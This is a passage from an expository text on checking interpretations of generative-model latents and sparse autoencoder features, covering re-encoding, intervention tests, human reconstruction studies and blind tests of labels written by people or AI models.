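To check such explanations, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original, beginning with those they had judged most important. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first. They also examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Few features in the early layers were most active away from their cause, but about 14 percent were at layer 22. The location of activity may therefore be most misleading for high-level latents, although they admit that their sorting was subjective.

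### Feeding samples back through the encoder

Re-encoding shows which latents a generated image evokes. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, turned it into a measurement for variational autoencoders. Let h(z) be the list of latent values we get by decoding z and encoding the resulting image, using the encoder's mean. To measure how latent j affects latent k:

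1. Draw z from the prior and compute h(z).
2. Replace z_j with a new draw from the prior, leave the other latents alone, and compute h again.
3. Record the change in h_k, the value the encoder gives to latent k.
4. Repeat many times and average the squared changes.

The result is one entry in the latent response matrix:

M_jk² = ½ E[(h_k(z with z_j replaced) − h_k(z))²]

A diagonal entry, M_jj, shows whether the encoder can detect a change in latent j. The entry is near 0 for a collapsed latent, because changing the latent doesn't change the image. If the encoder recovers the latent exactly, the change it recovers is the difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average square of that difference is 2, so the entry is 1. If the encoder always returned 0.6 times the true value, the entry would be 0.6.

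An off-diagonal entry shows how much changing latent j alters the encoder's value for latent k. If M_jk and M_kj are both large, the two latents probably need to be read together. For example, the heart's codes for different angles lie on a circle of radius 1.4, and at one angle both latents are 0.99. Changing the first to 0.2 moves the code off the circle. If the decoder draws the heart at the nearest angle, the encoder will return about 0.28 for the first latent and 1.37 for the second, even though we only changed the first.

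Leeb and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 24 latents and β = 4 on 3D-Shapes, a set of artificial images that each show one object in a simple room. A standard analysis, which uses only the encoder, found that dimension 4 correlated with the object's scale. The response matrix showed that changing dimension 20 also changed dimension 4, but not the reverse. Dimension 20 controlled the scale, and dimension 4 correlated with scale only because it depended on dimension 20. Someone who relied on the encoder's statistics might have labelled both latents "size".

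Leeb and colleagues call the resulting diagram a causal graph, but the term should be interpreted with care because dimensions 20 and 4 aren't directly connected inside the model. The effect passes through the generated image, so the arrow between them describes how the encoder responds to the decoder's output.

When the true factors are known, a second matrix can link latents to them. It limits the changes in a latent to values found among images that differ in only one factor, such as floor colour. In the same model, only dimensions 16 and 22 affected floor colour. Their codes formed ten clusters, one for each colour, so a traversal along either dimension alone could easily miss several colours.

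### The double helix

Re-encoding can also show where a traversal leaves the region that represents real data. Leeb and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,024 points scattered around a double helix, two strands wound around each other in three dimensions. Apart from noise, a point's strand and its position along that strand fully describe it. Their variational autoencoder had two latents to represent this information.

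Leeb and colleagues decoded and re-encoded points from all over the latent plane, which pulled them toward a narrow, curved region where the encoder had put the training data. They then drew two paths between the same pair of codes. The straight path left the region, and its decoded points jumped between strands twice. The path that stayed close to the region gave a much more sensible sequence. A traversal is also a straight path, so it can show similar jumps when it crosses an area where the encoder put no training data.

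Re-encoding can leave a code in place even when the code isn't close to real data. In the helix model, re-encoding hardly moved the codes in the curved region, but it also hardly moved some codes between regions, like a ball balanced on a ridge. Repeating the procedure can help distinguish the two kinds of code. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, each round moves a code toward regions of higher probability, and that a code can escape unstable resting points over repeated rounds.

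### What re-encoding misses

The response matrix depends on the choice of axes. In the earlier code, u combines size and brightness and v contrasts them. If the encoder recovers u and v exactly, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which looks ideal even though each latent changes both factors. The maps that Leeb and colleagues used to trace the curved regions also follow the axes, two at a time, and 24 latents make 276 pairs. Leeb and colleagues say that the maps don't scale well to the large representations of high-quality image generators, and they tested their tools mainly on small, artificial datasets.

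A score based on the second matrix is highest when each latent affects only one factor, even if the model doesn't capture every factor. On simulated images of a robot arm, a model with β = 8 got a perfect 1.00 on this score but 0.13 on a standard encoder-based measure.

The encoder and decoder can also share an error. Suppose the decoder draws an empty meadow for the cow latent, and the encoder has learned to turn that latent on for empty meadows. Re-encoding the sample then recovers the latent, even though a real cow in a barn leaves it off. Training can encourage this agreement, as in the sleep phase of a Helmholtz machine, so successful re-encoding is weak evidence about real images. Encoding real photographs of cows, including some in barns, is a better check. The encoder may also recover a latent from information in the generated output that people cannot see.

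*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's decoder may have a feature pointing in exactly the right direction even though the encoder never activates that feature when it should.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a similar check for language models that doesn't use the feature's own decoder to generate the test cases. The procedure is to collect 15 texts that activate a feature, have a language model write 10 similar ones, and count how many of those also activate it. Some features that looked easy to interpret often failed to activate on the new texts. In preliminary trials, giving the model a description of the feature along with the examples made the texts it wrote less likely to activate the feature.

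### Testing what the rest of the system does

Re-encoding a sample only shows how the encoder responds to it. To learn how later components use the latent, we have to intervene on it and measure the effect on an output, such as a classifier's answer, a policy's action or a value estimate.

The simplest test is to change the latent while keeping the input the same. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with IRIS, a world model of the video game Breakout. Linear probes on the hidden state recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly and explained about 85 percent of the variance in the ball's horizontal position. Zhang then shifted the hidden state along the directions the probes found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, and shifts along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball directions. Zhang concludes that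 the model uses both positions but relies more on the paddle's.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output. The test measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Comparing the effect with pushes of the same size in random directions would help. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) made a similar comparison in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Linear probes could read many task variables from the network's internal states, but removing the directions they found did about as much damage as removing random directions, and much less than intervening on the full state.

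The result of an intervention also depends on its direction and on the outcome measured. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a steering test that measured no effect because it pushed a feature the wrong way, into a range where the network's output is cut off at zero. Pushing both ways would have avoided this. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, one set of ablations barely changed the accuracy of individual output tokens but reduced the rate of valid paths by 32.5 percent.

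The next test is to remove the latent, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. This shows whether ordinary behaviour depends on the latent, whereas changing it shows only that it can affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied features in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. In one task, the model had to spot a pair of trigger words and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. On examples the model had got right, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 percent on average.

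A small effect from removal is harder to interpret, because later parts of the network can compensate for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, notes that when several features carry the same information, removing one leaves that information available from the others. It therefore relies on steering instead, though steering can push the model into states that never occur normally.

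A large effect can also mislead, because Hu and colleagues conclude that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain area immediately disrupted singing, although birds with permanent damage to the same area recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

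### Comparing the effect with what the samples predict

To test whether the samples explain how the system uses a latent, we need to use them to make a prediction. Suppose a delivery robot has two latents that both make its decoder draw a closed door. The first comes on when a closed door is in the camera's view, and the second when the robot has stored in memory that a door further along its route is closed. With either latent clamped on, 95 percent of the samples show a closed door, and the two sets of samples look the same.

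When we give the robot real camera images, it stops for 90 percent of those with a closed door and 10 percent of the rest. If a latent affected the robot in the same way as the picture it generates, turning it on should make the robot stop with probability

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

We then turn on each latent while the camera shows an open corridor:

| Latent turned on | Samples with a closed door | Stops predicted from samples | Stops measured |
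|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sees a closed door | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Memory of a closed door | 95% | 86% | 10% |

The samples predict the camera latent's effect well and the memory latent's effect very badly. The memory latent makes the robot choose another route, so it would appear to do nothing in a test that counted only stops. Re-encoding the samples would hint at the mismatch, because a picture of a closed door activates the camera latent whichever latent produced it, but it would not reveal what the memory latent does.

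A prediction can also fail because the samples include things that merely accompany the latent. A classifier would label most samples from the cow latent "outdoors" because of the grass, but turning the latent on while the classifier processes an image of a kitchen might not change its output at all.

In a simulation, we can also compare the result of an intervention with what would really have happened. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes this standard for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It warns that if a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction could score well by always reporting the mug's height. Steering with that probe should fail when the instruction names something else.

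Liu and Chen (2026) ran a demanding version of this comparison in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a world model with 192 hidden values on simulated collisions between two discs. Some of the training runs showed the effect of changing one disc's velocity. They then edited the model's hidden state once, using a combination of four directions, to represent a new velocity. The model predicted the next 12 steps without further observations of the discs, and they compared its predictions with the simulator's true result.

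The velocity edits met criteria set in advance, including comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target, and the result held in newly trained models. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these directions than a change in the next prediction would be, because the model had to carry the new velocity forward through its own dynamics. But edits to a disc's position failed the tests for side effects. The effect of a velocity edit also spread quickly to the other hidden values, so the four directions can be used to set the velocity but are not the only place where the model stores it.

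### Features whose effects don't match their names

Several recent experiments have found that a feature's apparent meaning can be a poor guide to its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features of Gemma 2 in two ways, both based on a list of the words each feature most directly promotes in the output. The input score is the share of the feature's activating words that are on its list. The output score measures how much turning the feature up makes the model favour the listed words.

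One feature, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up a long way made the model mostly repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". This makes sense for a feature that records the current word, since the model predicts the next one. Another feature had an input score of 0, but turning it up produced fluent text about hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Input scores tended to be high in early layers and output scores in late ones, and choosing features by their output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

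Even a feature with a clear role can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many prompts and compared the changes in the model's scores for possible next words. Of 239 features selected for tasks such as copying and applying rules, only 3 changed the scores in a consistent direction. Among features selected for factual knowledge, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did. They suggest that a feature that helps with copying raises the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. As with the top unit in the bars experiment, averaging the outputs would hide a fairly stable role.

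*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a network that identifies types of aircraft. Hiding the parts of the image associated with selected features often affected the network's predictions. Suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. The network used the evidence that the features corresponded to, but it evidently had other ways to represent that evidence.

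The features in these experiments were mostly named from the inputs that activate them, so the results are only indirect evidence about latents interpreted from generated images. They show that p(z|x) can be a poor guide to how the rest of the system uses a latent. Samples from p(x|z) add another possible source of error, because the decoder may include details that neither determine the latent's value nor matter downstream.

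Decoded pictures can also match the results of downstream tests. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a high-level planner to a world model that controls a block-pushing task. The planner chose latents as intermediate goals, and a low-level controller tried to reach them. For goals 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7 percent without the high-level planner to 38.7 percent with it. The pictures decoded from the intermediate goals were diffuse and didn't match positions the block could reach.

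The fault could have been in the goals, the controller or the decoder that drew the pictures. Giving the controller latents from real future frames raised success to 73.3 percent, which suggested the goals were at fault. The planner had found sequences that seemed to end very close to the target but passed through useless intermediate states. Restricting its search to actions like those in the training data gave sharper pictures, and success reached 64.0 percent when the robot also kept to its original sequence of goals.

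## Checking whether people read the samples correctly

The pictures a latent generates can help us predict what it does only if somebody has described them correctly. Usually a researcher looks at a row of images and labels it something like "smile" or "stroke width". Because the researcher wrote the label to fit those images, it nearly always sounds plausible, so its plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct.

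Selection weakens the evidence further, because a paper with space for six rows of samples will tend to show the six clearest latents, and readers don't see the rest. Viewers also name whatever changes most visibly. If a latent turns a face to the left and slightly lengthens the jaw, most people would write "turns left" and miss the jaw. If nobody tests the label on new images, a wrong label can stay in use indefinitely.

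### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people understood a model's latents by having them use the latents for a task:

1. The model generates a starting image and a target image from two different sets of latent values.
2. The participant sees both images, a slider for each latent, and a percentage that shows how closely the images match.
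3. The participant moves the sliders, which changes the starting image, until the match reaches 90 percent.
4. Anyone who has tried for 30 seconds without success may skip to the next image.

Ross and colleagues expected people to succeed more often, and with less effort, if they understood what the sliders did. To check this, they needed models whose latents they already knew to be clear or confusing. They used two artificial datasets with five known factors each. One was dSprites, the hearts, ovals and squares on which Higgins and colleagues had tested β-VAE. The other, Sinelines, consists of curves that add a straight line to a wave:

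x_t = z1 t + z2 + z3 sin(z4 t + z5)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, they compared three models with five latents. The ground-truth model's latents are the known factors. The plain autoencoder has no prior and learns only to compress and reconstruct its input. Its latents mixed the factors heavily. The latents of the variational autoencoder (VAE) also mixed the factors, but less.

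They also ran a more conventional test of one latent at a time. Participants saw an image and had to say whether a hidden latent was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For help, they could look at either groups of example images from each level or latent traversals. Each combination of dataset and task had 15 participants, recruited online, who worked with all three models.

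| Test | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, images rebuilt | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines, images rebuilt | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| dSprites, one latent, examples | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, one latent, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, one latent, examples | 81% | 67% | 65% |

The rebuilding task put the models in the expected order on both datasets. The one-latent test did not separate them reliably, and on Sinelines, people who saw examples did best with the model whose latents were most mixed up. They were also about equally confident with every model.

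Three people who did the tasks while thinking aloud helped explain this. In the one-latent test, they mostly matched pictures without working out what the latent meant. One began by forming hypotheses but found them irrelevant to the answers. The autoencoder's examples of high and low values sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial.

Some of the ground-truth questions, by contrast, were nearly impossible. The three levels of rotation in dSprites were near 0, 180 and 360 degrees. A square or an oval looks almost the same at all three, and a heart looks almost the same at 0 and 360. Someone who knew the latent was rotation would therefore get about a third of the squares and ovals right and two-thirds of the hearts, for an average of 44 percent. On Sinelines, a change in frequency is hard to see when the wave's amplitude is small.

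The layout of a traversal also affected how accurately people read it. Online participants struggled with questions about horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but answered those about vertical position almost perfectly.

The rebuilding task gave people more reason to learn what the latents did. One participant named all five of the ground-truth model's sliders for dSprites during the first question. With the VAE, the same person noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally and found this confusing. With an autoencoder, participants tended to give up on understanding the sliders and nudge them while watching the percentage. People can therefore rebuild an image without understanding the latents, but this strategy was slow and often failed.

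People did best with the ground-truth model for Sinelines, even though it can draw every curve in the dataset exactly. This counts against another explanation Ross and colleagues considered for their results, that some models have fewer possible images to search through. Their task is good evidence that people can learn to use a model's latents. But it only involves the decoder, so it can't show whether people would correctly predict what sets a latent or what the rest of a system does with it.

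### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare methods meant to give interpretable latents, because the true factors behind the digits are unknown. Each participant worked with only one model and had to rebuild images to a 75 percent match. With five continuous latents, people rebuilt 38 percent of images using the autoencoder, 40 percent using the VAE, and 62 percent using a β-TCVAE, which penalizes statistical dependence between latents. The best result was 73 percent, for a version of the β-TCVAE that also received each digit's label during training and had a separate control for choosing the digit. Participants in a think-aloud study said this control was a large part of what made the model easy, so the result owes much to a latent whose meaning the researchers had fixed in advance.

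Increasing the number of latents to ten barely changed the rates, which were 35 percent for the autoencoder and 71 percent for the labelled model. But the analysis excluded people who hadn't rebuilt a single digit, which left only 42 percent of participants with the larger autoencoder and 88 percent with the labelled model. If the excluded participants rebuilt nothing, the rates for all participants would be about 15 and 62 percent.

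The think-aloud participants could write their own labels for the sliders. With five latents, only about one in five participants labelled any given slider of the autoencoder. For the labelled model, several names agreed closely. All five people who used its five-latent version independently described one slider as controlling rotation or skew. But another slider of the same model received the labels "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and one about clockwise rotation. Any one of these might have looked convincing in a paper that printed only one person's reading.

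In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) used a similar task to test whether traversals help. They gave 138 people between one and ten sliders for an image generator trained on faces. In half the tasks, each slider had a strip of five preview images, in effect a short traversal. They left out the match percentage so that nobody could rely on it alone. The previews reduced the number of slider movements, but there was no evidence that people finished faster or got closer to the target. Each extra slider increased the number of movements by about 19 percent. Even with the previews, people didn't always understand what a slider did.

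### Synthetic images against real ones

Earlier tests of how well people read pictures mostly used the synthetic images that activation maximization produces. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people either synthetic images of this kind or real photographs that strongly activated the same unit, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with real ones (guessing would give 50 percent). They were also faster and more confident with the real ones. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for real ones.

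In that study, people did only slightly better on units chosen for their clear visualizations than on random units, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Experts did no better than lay people.

The new photographs came from opposite extremes, so a rough idea of the unit was often enough. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and were asked which copy would still activate the unit strongly. They were right 67 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 66 to 67 percent with other kinds. Without any reference images they still scored 60 percent, only about 7 points lower, presumably because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters.

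Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic visualizations can be entirely misleading. They added a small circuit to a recognition network to detect whether the input was a photograph or a visualization in progress. They could then make the network produce whatever visualizations they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

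Geirhos and colleagues next tested a network that nobody had tampered with, and the visualizations still looked unrepresentative. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity for real images of a class differed about as much from the activity for a visualization of that class as from the activity for unrelated images. They also proved that knowing which image activates a unit most doesn't let you predict its response to other images unless you already know a lot about the unit. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

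Their proof concerns the extremes of a unit's response, so it doesn't rule out learning more from a large set of samples. But the experiments with real photographs are directly useful here, because someone who labels a latent from generated images can also look at real images that give it high and low values, as Müller and colleagues did with their lemons.

### Measuring what people get right by luck

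In a two-choice test, people can score above the 50 percent expected from guessing even when the reference images reveal little about the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated a test from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. People still scored 60.0 percent on one network and 53.6 percent on another, because they could rule out an answer by seeing what the unit did not respond to.

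The new chance baselines change which network looks more interpretable. The 2023 study reported 83 percent for the first network and 80 percent for the second, but the first is 23 points above chance and the second is about 26 points above.

Colin and colleagues then showed people images that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions marked. They asked them either to click where the feature would be active in a new image or to describe it in their own words, rather than choose between two options. They analysed answers from 377 people about six vision networks. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network, yet these descriptions were the least consistent with one another. DINOv2 also came last in the clicking test, so a label needs testing even when people are confident in it.

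Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were much easier to interpret. This comparison covered only six networks, and the 2023 study had found no such relationship among individual units. If the pattern holds more widely, a high-level latent that affects the entire image will be harder to label than one that affects only the eyes.

### When an AI model reads the pictures

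An AI model can label far more latents than people can. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such models to explain each latent of a generative model and measured how uncertain the explanations were. *LatentExplainer* (2024) scored similar explanations by comparing their wording with reference text. Comparing wording is a poor test of a label, because "moves the shape left" and "moves the shape right" have almost the same wording.

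More recent work tests labels on new images and shows that AI readers also name the most visible thing. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models label features of their own image encoders in two ways. First, they gave the model the five images that activated a feature most, with the active regions highlighted. Second, they gave it a blank white image, turned the feature up inside the encoder, and had the model describe what it "saw". The second method resembles clamping a latent and decoding it into words.

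For one feature, the first method gave the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the second described only branches and berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which the two methods' labels differed greatly in how well they matched the active regions. The first method named an animal for more than 40 percent of these features, although the second method's labels described the background. Hiding everything outside the active regions reduced that share to less than 8 percent.

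The labels were tested by having an image generator draw new pictures from them. The score was the probability that one of these pictures would activate the feature more than a random photograph would, so a useless label should score about 0.5. With Google's Gemma 3, labels from the highlighted images scored 0.79, labels from the blank image scored 0.68, and labels from both methods together scored 0.84. Random directions and swapped features did substantially worse.

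A good score still doesn't show that a network has learned the feature in question. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran automatic labelling on language models with their trained weights and then with random ones. In many settings, the labels scored about as well with random weights. They recommend running this comparison routinely.

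### A blind test for a label

These results suggest the following procedure for a model with continuous latents:

1. Choose the latents by a rule set in advance, such as 20 picked at random from all those that haven't collapsed.
2. For each latent, generate 100 pairs of images and discard none. The two images in a pair differ only in that latent, which is low in one and high in the other. Everything else varies from pair to pair.
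3. Show a first reader 20 of the pairs, with the values marked. The reader writes a label that gives a direction, such as "higher values make the strokes thicker", and can't change it afterwards.
4. Give the label to a second reader who hasn't seen those pairs. For each of 40 new pairs in random left-right order, this reader picks the image with the higher value.
5. As a control, have the second reader judge the last 40 pairs using the label of another latent picked at random, without revealing which label is the real one.
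6. Report both scores for every latent, including those that nobody could label.

The second reader never sees labelled example images, which prevents the picture matching that spoiled the one-latent test. Either role can be filled by a person or an AI model. If the latent is periodic, the low and high values should be less than half a turn apart so they don't look the same.

Suppose the second reader gets 31 of 40 pairs right using the real label, or 77.5 percent, and 22 of 40 using the random one, or 55 percent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. Using the random label as the comparison gives

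0.775 − 0.55 = 0.225

The label therefore raises accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Guessing would give 20 correct answers on average, and 31 or more only about once in 2,900 tests. Even if the reader's true baseline were 55 percent, a score this high would occur only about once in 370 tests.

The more latents we test, the higher a score should be before we trust it. A reader who only guesses has a 4 percent chance of getting at least 26 of 40 right. But if 20 labels are all useless, the chance that at least one reaches 26 is 56 percent, and a paper that reported only that label would look convincing. Requiring 30 correct answers reduces the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 2 percent.

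Another reader can repeat the test to show whether the label is clear. If the two readers choose the same image in 34 of 40 pairs, they agree 85 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the 50 percent agreement expected by chance:

(0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A low kappa would suggest that the readers understood the label differently, as might happen with a word like "Widthish".

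Even a high score doesn't rule out a competing label. Suppose each test pair for the cow latent in the earlier example contains one random image with the latent on and one with it off. A reader with the label "cow" would pick the correct image about 97 percent of the time, but a reader with the label "grass" would still be right 85 percent of the time. To tell the two labels apart, we need pairs where they lead to different answers, such as a cow in a barn and an empty meadow. Real photographs are the best source of these pairs, and the encoder can compute the latent's value for each one.
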